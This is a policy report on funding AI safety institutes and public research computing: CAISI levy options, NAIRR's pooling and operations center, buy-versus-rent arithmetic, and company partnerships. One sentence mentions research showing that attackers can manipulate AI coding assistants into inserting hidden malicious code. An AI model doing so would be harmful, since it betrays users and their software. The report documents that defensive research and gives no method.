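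Institutes can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, nonprofit research body or state government can lend an employee to a US federal agency for up to two years, which can be extended to four. The home institution can keep paying some or all of the employee's salary, which helps agencies that cannot match private-sector pay. The act does not cover employees of for-profit companies.

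Borrowed staff have to follow the main federal conflict-of-interest law, which makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse, an employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job. An engineer on loan from an AI developer under some other scheme could not test that developer's models. She might also have to avoid its rivals' models, since a bad result for one company can be worth a lot to another, and with only five main developers in the field she would then have little to do.

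Hiring former employees of AI companies raises a milder version of the problem. US federal ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides that its need for them outweighs the concern. The UK's AI Security Institute has relied heavily on people from the industry. It lists a chief technology officer who used to lead a team at OpenAI, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models when he took over the original task force in 2023. A government that refused to hire people with these backgrounds would have trouble finding staff who understood the models.

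### Raising $100 million from five developers

Obernolte suggested $100 million a year for CAISI. If Congress raised that from five developers, the total would be small for the industry, about 0.02 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in 2025. How Congress divided it would matter much more to a small developer than to a large one.

The companies in the table are invented. Together they earn $100 billion a year from AI models and use 100 units of training compute. One unit is 10^26 calculations, the threshold above which California's 2025 law treats a model as a frontier model. A flat fee of $20 million per developer, a charge of 0.1 per cent of AI revenue, and a charge of $1 million per unit of compute would each raise $100 million.

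| Developer | AI revenue | Training compute | Flat fee | Revenue charge | Compute charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 30 units | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| B | $30 billion | 20 units | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| C | $20 billion | 25 units | $20 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| D | $8 billion | 10 units | $20 million | $8 million | $10 million |
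| E | $2 billion | 15 units | $20 million | $2 million | $15 million |

The flat fee is the easiest to collect, but it takes 1 per cent of E's revenue and only 0.05 per cent of A's. The revenue charge takes the same percentage of revenue from each company, but CAISI would depend on A for 40 per cent of its budget. Officials would also have to decide how much of a company's income came from AI when it sold a chatbot together with email and office software.

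A compute charge matches the amount of testing needed more closely, since the models that need the most examination are often the ones that took the most compute to train. But it is hard on E, a newcomer that is training large models before it has many customers. The income is also unstable, because a developer might train a huge model one year and nothing comparable the next. If all five developers found ways to train equally good models with half the compute, CAISI would lose half its income but have just as much to test.

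Suppose A leaves, either because it has stopped developing frontier models or because the scheme was voluntary and it no longer wants to take part. CAISI can then accept a smaller budget or charge the others more.

| | Flat fee | Revenue charge | Compute charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget if rates stay the same | $80 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| B's payment if CAISI still raises $100 million | $25 million | $50 million | $29 million |
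| C's payment | $25 million | $33 million | $36 million |
| D's payment | $25 million | $13 million | $14 million |
| E's payment | $25 million | $3 million | $21 million |

Under the revenue charge, each remaining payer pays two-thirds more, and B then supplies half the budget. If the scheme were voluntary, B would have good reason to leave next, and CAISI's managers would know this when they reported on their tests of B's models. Under a compulsory levy, payers could not threaten to leave, but they could still fail, merge with a rival or lobby Congress for a lower rate.

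Congress could reduce the damage if a company stops paying by letting CAISI build up a reserve equal to its largest payer's annual contribution. Under the revenue charge, the reserve would be $40 million, or almost five months' spending. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent would fill it in four years. Congress could also pay for the permanent staff from appropriations and use the levy only for computing and extra tests, which CAISI can cut back quickly.

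## Building, pooling or renting computing for researchers

Unlike a safety institute, a research resource spends much of its money on chips that lose value within a few years. A government that supplies computing to researchers must decide who owns the chips, who pays when they are idle and who chooses the projects. NAIRR relies mostly on machines that other organizations own or that NSF pays for through other budgets. Britain bought its own machines, and India pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent computing from private companies.

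### Four ways to supply compute

A government can own a computer, usually by paying a university or national laboratory to buy and run it. Taxpayers then carry the whole risk. If researchers leave half the chips idle, the government has still paid for them, and after four or five years newer chips will do far more work with the same electricity. In return, the government controls who uses the computer. A public research funder normally invites applications, and a panel of scientists ranks them.

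Pooling means sharing time on machines that other organizations already own. Universities, laboratories and companies each set aside some computing time, and a central office judges applications and sends each accepted project to a suitable machine. The owners bear the risk of idle or outdated chips, although taxpayers still bear it through another budget when the owner is public. Each owner decides how much time to offer and can stop offering it.

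A government can also buy computing time from a commercial cloud company and give it to researchers. If it pays by the hour, the company bears the loss when chips sit idle or become outdated. If the government commits to renting the same chips for several years, it gets a lower price but bears the loss if they sit idle. The agency that pays for the time chooses which projects receive it.

Under a subsidy, the researcher or start-up rents chips from a cloud company, and the government pays part of the bill. The cloud company bears the risk of owning the chips. Users who qualify under the scheme's rules decide what to run, and they have a reason not to waste hours because they pay a share of the cost. However, a university group with no computing budget cannot afford even the reduced price.

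### The task force's plan for NAIRR

The 2020 act set up the NAIRR task force to investigate whether a national resource was feasible and how the government could sustain one. According to NSF, Congress wanted 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organizations. The task force started work in June 2021 and held 11 public meetings.

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended pooling computers from several suppliers. One federal agency would house the programme and pay an independent organization to run its portal, allocate computing time and support users. Several agencies would hold competitions to choose the universities, laboratories or companies that would supply the computers. The pool would have an open zone for ordinary research and a secure one for legally protected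 data, such as medical records.

The task force wanted the pool to serve many users at once and also to let a few train very large models, but these aims compete for the same chips. A pool of 1,000 chips could serve 250 groups with four chips each, or one group could use all of them for a large training run while the others wait.

It put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The government would spend $750 million on computing and other resources every two years, for a total of $2.25 billion, and each batch would last six years. The operating organization would need $55 million to $65 million a year and outside evaluators another $5 million a year, or roughly $400 million in total.

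Buying in batches limits the problem of outdated chips, because part of the pool is always less than two years old. Even so, six years is a long time to use an AI chip. The Energy Department's contribution to the pilot included time on Summit, a supercomputer that began operating in 2018. The department retired it in November 2024, ten months after the pilot opened.

The task force based its estimate on recent prices, current use and expected growth in the number of AI researchers. It did most of this work before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it probably underestimated demand.

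Congress has provided far less than that. The plan averages $433 million a year, and NAIRR's $30 million for FY2026 is about 7 per cent of that. This comparison slightly understates NSF's spending, because most of the planned money was for machines, and NSF pays for its largest machines separately. For example, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $81 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas. The head of the center building the facility expects NAIRR's users to rely on it for their largest projects (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, 2026).

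### How the pilot matches projects to machines

The task force had suggested a pilot as a quick way to start while Congress considered the full plan. NSF built it largely from resources it already had. Its list includes university supercomputers such as Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2, Expanse and Anvil, and CloudBank, a service that helps researchers use commercial clouds. Other agencies added computing time, data and expertise, and companies donated cloud credits and access to models. NAIRR is therefore mainly a pool of existing resources, with some commercial cloud time.

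An applicant looks through the resources on the NAIRR portal and writes a short proposal that explains the research question, the method and the computing needed. Reviewers consider whether the project is worthwhile and whether the chosen machine suits it. If they approve it, the applicant receives an account with a fixed amount of computing time. A group that does not yet know how much computing it needs can ask for a small start-up allocation, as the Cornell University researchers who studied knots did.

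Projects need to be matched to suitable machines because the machines differ. A team that wants to train one large model needs many chips with fast connections between them. A teacher with 200 students needs a simple service that runs in a web browser, and a hospital researcher may need a secure system that the hospital's lawyers will accept. NSF divides the work along similar lines, running the sections for research, classrooms, and data and models, while the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead the secure section.

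NAIRR provides no salaries, so a research group needs other funding to pay students or programmers. This favours established laboratories over small colleges, even when both get the same number of computing hours.

The projects vary widely. NSF describes an agricultural institute that trained a model to recognize insects, weeds and plant diseases using more than 134 million images with text descriptions. Researchers at UC San Diego are developing a model to help plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. In work close to that of a safety institute, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code while their output looked normal.

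NAIRR had supported over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states after 18 months, and more than 600 teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states after two years. In September 2026, NSF counted over 800 projects, while Bruch gave a total of about 900, probably because the higher figure included teachers.

These totals count a three-month test and a year of heavy computing as one project each. NSF's announcements don't include total chip-hours, which would better measure NAIRR's size, or the number of rejected or reduced requests, which would help show how much demand it fails to meet.

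### The operations center

The operations center's $35 million award averages $7 million a year over five years. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to $35 million in total for up to five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* incorrectly reported in 2025 that NSF planned to spend $35 million annually.

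The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. Besides supporting users, they will build a single portal, connect data collections to computers and coordinate the organizations that supply resources. They must also set up a forum in which users can elect a chair and a board, which would give researchers an organized way to raise complaints.

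The center can make existing computers easier to use, but under the call for proposals it cannot spend its award on research projects, on buying or running the computers that researchers use, or on competitions to choose which resources join NAIRR. NSF and the other agencies still choose those resources and pay for any new computers.

Seven million dollars a year is about one-eighth of what the task force thought an operating organization would need. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice, because separately funded teams still do part of the pilot's daily work. The center is supposed to plan how to take over those tasks, and may then need more money. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and can renew the award for another five years if the center has done well and funds are available.

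### State and regional hubs

In the summer of 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs. A hub is a group of universities and colleges that shares computing across a state or several neighbouring states, preferably with help from state governments, companies and charities. NSF plans to support about ten at first and will make only one award per state or region. The first applications were due on 4 November 2026.

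*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires each group to pay for all computing, data storage, software and cloud services. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff, training and new teaching materials. Applicants must show that they have or are acquiring the computing, and that it will be available for the full five years of the award.

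Each hub can expect $4 million to $12 million over those five years. Ten awards of $12 million would cost $120 million, more than the programme has, so some hubs will get less. A hub with $10 million could spend $2 million a year, enough to employ about ten specialists at $200,000 each, including benefits and overheads.

The case for this division is that universities often find it easier to get a donor to pay for a supercomputer than for the people who keep it useful. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, argued in NSF's announcement that regional partners could together pay for computing on a scale that no federal program "could achieve alone". Whether a federal program could do so depends on how much Congress is willing to spend. The British government bought two AI supercomputers outright, and NSF is building a large one in Texas.

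The programme may also widen the gap it is meant to close. NSF describes access to AI computing as highly uneven across the country, but it will give the money to groups that can raise funds for their own chips. It also expects to make larger awards to hubs with more computing and more users. States with rich universities and local technology companies therefore have an advantage. Three provisions should help other applicants, although none of them pays for chips: NSF offers planning grants to groups that need more time, lets several states apply together, and asks hubs to include smaller institutions and community colleges.

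#### The reported $400 million

NSF's published figures account for at most $165 million in NAIRR funding, not the roughly $400 million that some reports say NSF is adding. That total includes $135 million over several years, with $35 million for the operations center and $100 million for the hubs, plus NAIRR's $30 million appropriation for FY2026. It would be lower if some of the center's money comes out of that appropriation.

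The sum also looks too large for the office that houses NAIRR. NSF (2026) told a research workshop that its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure made about 380 awards worth $249 million in FY2025, across all its programmes and not counting the Texas facility. The president's request for FY2027 would cut NSF's total AI spending by about a third from the $965 million planned for FY2025.

Funding for the hubs could total $400 million if it included money from states, companies and charities. For example, if ten hubs raised $30 million each, they would add $300 million to NSF's $100 million. NSF would then be providing only a quarter of the total, and nobody has yet reported how much the hubs have raised.

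### Programmes in other countries and in US states

The figures in the table come from the governments' own announcements. They cover different periods, and some describe plans, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Who owns or runs the machines | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | $30 million for FY2026, with most machines in other budgets | No single total | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | Researchers, teachers and students |
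| AI Research Resource, Britain | £300 million at first, with up to £1 billion more planned | About 6,500 in the first two machines | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | Researchers, UK AISI and some companies |
| AI factories, European Union | About €10 billion from the EU and member states, 2021 to 2027 | About 24,000 in the largest machine | A European public body and the host institutions | Start-ups, small companies and researchers |
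| AI gigafactories, European Union (planned) | Part of a proposed €20 billion fund | About 100,000 each | Public-private partnerships | Developers and users of very large models |
| Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, Canada | C$2 billion over five years | No fixed total | Public institutions and private companies | Researchers and companies |
| IndiaAI compute programme | About ₹46 billion over five years | More than 38,000 on offer | Private cloud companies | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
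| Empire AI, New York | $275 million from the state at launch | 96 in the first machine, with more added since | A nonprofit consortium | Researchers at member institutions |
| CalCompute, California | None in the act that proposed it | None | Preferably the University of California | Researchers and others, still to be settled |

Britain is the clearest example of public ownership. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel chips, shows a risk of owning hardware. Intel began winding down that line of chips in 2024, months after the machine went into service, so Dawn's users have had to write software for a product with no direct successor. In 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

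The British government also has a Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to invest in AI start-ups in return for shares. Ministers hope to make a profit on these investments, whereas scientists who apply for and get time on Isambard-AI give up nothing in return. The unit often appears in the same announcements as the AI Research Resource, but counting its £500 million as support for research computing would greatly exaggerate what scientists receive.

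The European Union and its member states share ownership of supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body that buys the machines. The EU pays up to half the cost of most AI machines and the host country provides the rest. The EU receives computing time in proportion to its share of the cost. Expert panels allocate much of the EU's time, while each host country allocates its own. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with training and technical help. The factories give start-ups and small companies more priority than NAIRR does.

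The planned gigafactories would be several times larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private partners would provide most of the money. They are meant for training and running very large models. An academic who needs eight chips for a month would gain little directly from a gigafactory, though it might free some capacity on the older machines.

Canada's strategy combines public ownership with two kinds of subsidy. When the government launched it in December 2024, it set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$700 million to encourage companies to build data centres. Another C$300 million would help smaller companies pay for computing, covering a larger share of the bill if they used a Canadian provider. Academic researchers benefit mainly from the supercomputer funding, which is about half of the C$2 billion total.

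India relies most heavily on subsidies. The government invited cloud companies to bid a price per chip-hour and asked higher bidders to match the lowest bids. It pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the companies had offered more than 38,000 chips at an average subsidized price of about ₹65 (less than one US dollar) an hour. The average includes older and weaker chips, so it is not the price of an H100.

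If few users come, the Indian companies bear most of the loss. That protects taxpayers, but it also means that 38,000 is the number of chips on offer, not the number in use. Large awards can also take up much of the supply. In 2025 the government promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to train an Indian language model. That is more than a tenth of the chips on offer, and enough to give 500 university groups eight each.

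New York's Empire AI resembles the hubs that NSF wants elsewhere. The state, several universities and private donors created it in 2024 with about $400 million, of which the state promised $275 million. Researchers at the member institutions share its machines, which are at the University at Buffalo. The private donors included Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and NSF lists the Secunda Innovation Fund among the organizations that intend to support hubs. A researcher at a college outside the consortium has no automatic right to use Empire AI, which is a common weakness of computing that members pay for.

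CalCompute, California's public computing cluster, is still a plan. The state's 2025 law on frontier models provides for a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the act itself provided no money.

### Should a university buy or rent a thousand chips?

A university consortium that wants 1,000 H100 chips for four years can buy them or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Whether it should buy or rent depends mostly on use, the share of hours in which a chip is running researchers' work. Over four years, or 35,040 hours, 1,000 chips provide about 35 million chip-hours. Researchers need 14 million of those at 40 per cent use and 28 million at 80 per cent.

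The prices are round assumptions in the range that American buyers faced in 2025 and 2026:

- A chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server, network and storage.
- Space in a data centre costs $2.5 million a year, and repairs cost $2 million.
- Each chip and its supporting equipment, including cooling, draws 1.6 kilowatts when busy and 0.6 when idle, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Owning requires ten staff and renting requires four, mainly to help users, at $200,000 a year each.
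- Renting costs $3 per chip-hour, and the consortium pays only for the hours it uses.

The assumed purchase cost is $50,000 per chip, including four years of space. Isambard-AI cost more, at about £41,000 ($55,000) per chip.

| Cost over four years | Buy, 40% use | Rent, 40% use | Buy, 80% use | Rent, 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | $40.0 million | – | $40.0 million | – |
| Space and repairs | $18.0 million | – | $18.0 million | – |
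| Power | $3.5 million | – | $4.9 million | – |
| Staff | $8.0 million | $3.2 million | $8.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Rental charges | – | $42.0 million | – | $84.1 million |
| **Total** | **$69.5 million** | **$45.2 million** | **$70.9 million** | **$87.3 million** |
| Cost per hour used | $4.96 | $3.23 | $2.53 | $3.11 |

Renting saves about $24 million at 40 per cent use, while buying saves about $16 million at 80 per cent. The renter's bill almost doubles when use doubles, but an owner pays nearly the same whether the chips are busy or idle, because power, the only ownership cost here that changes with use, is a small part of the total.

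To find the point at which the two cost the same, let *u* be the level of use, from 0 to 1. Owning costs $68.1 million plus $3.5 million × *u*. The $68.1 million includes the power that the chips would draw if they stood idle for all four years. Renting costs $3.2 million for staff plus $105.1 million × *u*. Setting them equal gives:

68.1 + 3.5*u* = 3.2 + 105.1*u*

*u* = 64.9 ÷ 101.6 ≈ 0.64

Buying is therefore cheaper if researchers keep the chips busy more than about 64 per cent of the time. Large national supercomputers often exceed that level because they have long queues of jobs that can run at night. A single department whose members all want chips in the month before a conference deadline may fall well short.

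The result depends heavily on the rental price. At $4 an hour, buying becomes cheaper than renting at 47 per cent use. At $2, it becomes cheaper only at 97 per cent, which almost no research center could sustain. H100 rental prices fell steeply between 2023 and 2025, then rose in early 2026. Buying protects a center from further increases but means it won't save money if rental prices fall again.

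The other assumptions matter less but can still change the decision. If the consortium could sell its chips for $10 million after four years, or already had a suitable room and paid nothing for space, the break-even point would drop to 54 per cent. Average use would fall if the chips became so outdated that researchers lost interest in the fourth year. A machine that was busy 80 per cent of the time for three years and 20 per cent in the fourth would average 65 per cent, and the owner would barely come out ahead.

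If the consortium instead reserved all 1,000 chips for four years at a discounted $2 per chip per hour, it would pay about $73 million including staff, however little it used them. That is slightly more than buying would cost and far more than renting by the hour at 40 per cent use. The consortium would still avoid a large upfront payment and the need to find a building.

The type of funding available may determine whether a government buys or rents computing, regardless of which costs less. A one-off grant or donation suits a purchase, but the owner then has to find about $7.5 million a year for space, repairs, power and staff. An agency funded one year at a time can rent more easily, although researchers lose access as soon as its budget falls. NSF's hubs cover part of an owner's annual costs by paying for staff, but the consortium has to pay for power.

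Pooling can also make ownership cheaper by raising use. Two universities that each bought 1,000 chips and kept them busy 40 per cent of the time would spend $139 million in total. If they shared one set of 1,000 chips, the same work would keep it busy 80 per cent of the time and cost $70.9 million, saving almost half, provided that their busiest weeks did not coincide too often. When they did, the universities could rent extra chips for a short time or send some work elsewhere. NSF encourages hubs that have their own machines to join national networks so that they can borrow capacity when they are full and lend it when chips are idle.

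## What companies contribute and on what terms

Companies donate computing and models to NAIRR, build supercomputers with the Energy Department, and let safety institutes test unreleased models. Officials often call these arrangements public-private partnerships, although in some the company donates computing time and in others it gains the use of a public site.

### Five arrangements with one name

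| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who allocates | Who can withdraw | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated computing and models (NAIRR) | The donor | NSF, often with the donor's staff | The donor, by not renewing its pledge | Publicity, research contacts and possible customers |
| Machine with shared costs (Lux, gigafactories) | The supplier, or the partners in shares | Each partner, for its own hours | Each partner, as the contract allows | Computing time, a site and sometimes public money |
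| Private data centre on public land | The company owns the chips and the government keeps the land | The company | Each side, as the lease allows | Land, and often a quicker route to power and permits |
| Joint research fund (Alignment Project) | The fund, once a donor has paid | The public body that runs it | A donor, before its next payment | Research it can use and a public link with safety |
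| Access to models for testing (CAISI, UK AISI) | The developer | The developer chooses the models and the institute chooses the tests | Either side | Free expert testing |

Private data centres on public land do the least for academic researchers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for such projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A company that builds at one of these sites pays for the data centre and decides who uses it. The government can charge rent or ask for computing time, but researchers get computing time only if the lease reserves some for them.

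### What NAIRR's partners pledged

NSF publishes a list of what each partner promised during the pilot. Seven of the pledges have a dollar value, and the rest are stated as chip-hours, numbers of projects or general offers of help. The table shows all seven of those with a dollar value and four of the others.

| Partner | Pledge | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Cloud computing, software, training and expert help | $30 million, including $24 million of computing |
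| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud service | $20 million |
| Datavant | Tools for linking health records without exposing identities | $2.6 million |
| Vocareum | Online programming notebooks and cloud services for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
| OpenAI | Credits for using its models, and ChatGPT accounts | Up to $1.25 million |
| Omidyar Network | Computing, staff time and expertise | $0.5 million |
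| OpenMined | Cloud credits for work with sensitive data | Up to $0.5 million |
| Voltage Park | 1 million H100 chip-hours, with staff support | None |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 chip-hours for training a scientific model | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects | None |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | None |

The stated values add up to about $57 million, almost 90% of it from Nvidia and Microsoft. *NAIRR and Beyond* (2025), an article by a consultant for UIDP, an association of universities and companies, gives a higher estimate of $80 million a year from industry, compared with $30 million from NSF. If that is right, pledges without a published price must make up most of the total.

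NSF's list omits how the companies calculated their figures, which can vary greatly with the method. Voltage Park's million hours would be worth $3 million at a rental price of $3 an hour, or $7 million at a cloud company list price of $7. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the donor's main extra cost would be electricity, which would come to about $100,000 at one extra kilowatt per busy chip and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The fairest measure is probably the lowest price at which a researcher could have rented similar chips, because that is what the gift saved the researcher.

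The gifts added a lot of computing, whatever price the donors put on them. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 analysis by Georgetown University's research center CSET, estimated that AI projects' time on the pilot's first public machines allowed about 3.2 × 10^24 calculations, or roughly 1.2 million H100-hours if every chip ran at full speed. Voltage Park's gift alone was nearly as large. Summit, which the Energy Department retired in November 2024, supplied almost 88 per cent of the public machines' combined speed, so the pilot soon needed replacements.

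Researchers also used most of what the companies offered. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) reported that 80 per cent of partners' resources were in use after the first year. She counted 172 projects that industry supported and 266 that federal agencies supported, including some that had support from both.

Some of the other pledges were worth less to researchers than the partners' names might suggest. Meta offered to collaborate on research with its Llama models, which anyone could already download under Meta's licence. Hewlett Packard Enterprise proposed discounts on supercomputing as well as free computing time. Intel and AMD offered help with using their own hardware.

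### How much control donors keep

Some donors restricted how their contributions could be used. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported at the launch that most of OpenAI's credits were for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and the rest for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. A scientist who wanted the credits for chemistry did not qualify.

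Donors also help choose projects. In its call for an operations center, NSF describes partners' technical staff as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". For its largest groups of chips, Microsoft prefers projects that can start immediately and keep the chips in full use. This preference avoids waste, but it favours groups that have trained large models before over the groups NAIRR most wants to bring in.

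Companies have more say in the pilot's Deep Partnerships, in which they work closely with a few research teams. The partnerships have their own offers, deadlines and review, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). In August 2025, Microsoft planned to support up to three projects with up to $3.5 million in credits each, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The teams had to spend the credits by 15 June 2026, less than ten months later. Red Hat Research's *Red Hat-IBM Research announce the selection of NAIRR Deep Partnership projects* (2025) describes another Deep Partnership, in which IBM Research, Red Hat and the Mass Open Cloud are working with eight university projects on open-source AI infrastructure.

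A close partnership with a company gives a research team engineers as well as chips, and the engineers may be harder to find elsewhere. But companies may favour projects that advance their own products, leaving less support for work whose results might embarrass them.

Donated computing can also run out. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns applicants that resources may leave the pilot once projects have claimed all the contributions. A doctoral student who needs the same system for four years therefore takes a risk by building a thesis around donated credits.

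### The Energy Department's shared supercomputers

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and laboratories for scientific research that uses AI. A month earlier the department had announced two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lux and Discovery, which are now part of the programme. AMD, which supplies the chips, describes them as a combined $1 billion of public and private investment.

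Only Lux follows the new partnership model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oracle helped AMD and the laboratory develop Lux. According to an Oak Ridge official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, the laboratory leases the machine instead of buying it. The laboratory runs Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling. The Department of Energy is acquiring Discovery by traditional procurement, so a large part of the $1 billion may be public money for that machine, and the total does not show how much the companies are risking.

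The Department of Energy and AMD will share the computing power from their supercomputer partnership, an official told Reuters, whose report appears in IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025). The department's announcement also mentions sharing but gives no percentages, so outsiders cannot judge whether the public got a good deal.

The share of the machine's hours the laboratory should get also depends on how much it pays to lease the machine. Suppose the companies supply a machine worth $200 million and the laboratory spends $50 million on power, cooling and staff. If hours were divided in proportion to cost, the laboratory would get one-fifth. If it also paid the companies $100 million in rent, its contribution would rise to $150 million and theirs would fall to $100 million, raising its share to three-fifths.

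The department expects shared investment to cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". Lux was on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers by November 2026, about 13 months after the announcement, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*. Discovery should arrive in 2028 and start operating in 2029. But Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery depends on a later design. The partnership probably saved time, but comparing the two machines' dates overstates how much.

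### Who pays for a European gigafactory

The European Union has set out its terms in much more detail. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of an AI gigafactory's computing infrastructure. The participating governments must together pay at least as much as the EU. A consortium, which can include chip suppliers, pays the rest of the capital cost and all the running costs.

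The EU and the governments receive computing time in proportion to their share of the capital cost, as they do on EuroHPC's existing supercomputers. Suppose a gigafactory with 100,000 chips has computing infrastructure that costs €3 billion, plus €300 million a year to run for five years. If the EU and the governments each pay 17 per cent, their side and the consortium would divide the costs and the hours as follows.

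| | EU and governments | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | €1.02 billion | €1.98 billion |
| Running costs over five years | None | €1.5 billion |
| Share of total cost | 23% | 77% |
| Share of computing time | 34% | 66% |

The public side would get the equivalent of 34,000 chips and pay less than a quarter of the total cost. In return, the consortium would get about €1 billion towards a machine, most of which it could use or sell as it likes. The consortium risks not finding enough customers to cover the running costs.

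The EU can take its share by owning part of the machine through EuroHPC for at least five years, or by promising in advance to buy computing time worth up to the same 17 per cent. Buying time is simpler, but if the consortium went bankrupt, the EU would have a claim for undelivered hours instead of a share of the chips.

Public bodies can use the EU's computing time for free, and so can small companies for their own innovation. A board of public funders must approve any change in the gigafactory's ultimate ownership or strategic purpose. The host must also provide a yearly audit of how it used the EU's computing time.

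The rules on suppliers are looser. A consortium must choose its suppliers through an open and fair process only if it has no chip or equipment supplier among its members. If it has one, its contract must contain extra safeguards against conflicts of interest. A chipmaker could therefore join a consortium and sell it chips without competing for the order.

### The Alignment Project's co-funders

UK AISI's Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund totals over £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The release does not include the amounts given by Microsoft and the other funders.

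The other companies involved are Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The public funders include UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The remaining partners are the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

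The AI Security Institute reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The total awarded is about the size of the whole fund in February, so a second round of similar size would need new money. The companies could then have more influence than in the first round, because they could see which research the institute favoured before contributing again.

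UK AISI oversees the choice of projects, and OpenAI has said that its money will not affect it, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* from the news aggregator Particle.news. The expert advisers who help guide the fund's research priorities include someone who works at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. They also include academics and an independent safety researcher, so no company controls the group.

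The arrangement is still a little awkward because UK AISI accepts research money from companies whose models it tests. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing each funder's contribution and separating the staff who raise the money from the testers.

### Testing agreements as contributions in kind

A developer that lets an institute test an unreleased model also contributes in kind. An institute can pay for ordinary access to a model once it is on sale, but only the developer can provide the model earlier or without its safeguards.

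The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and do joint research with them.

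When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said that developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to do so without safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

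Britain's AI Security Institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". It can share what it learns with its allies. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to the American institute, according to Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

NIST does not explain in either of its announcements what the institute may publish. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, each after the company had released the model. The reports do not show whether the companies could have prevented publication.

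#### Why consent weakens the institute

A developer can usually get its way on the length of a test and on publication because CAISI has more to lose if they do not agree. Suppose a developer offers CAISI four days with a new model and asks to approve anything the center publishes. If CAISI refuses and waits to test the version that goes on sale, it loses any chance to find a serious flaw before the model reaches the public. The developer loses some free testing, but it can hire a private firm or use its own staff.

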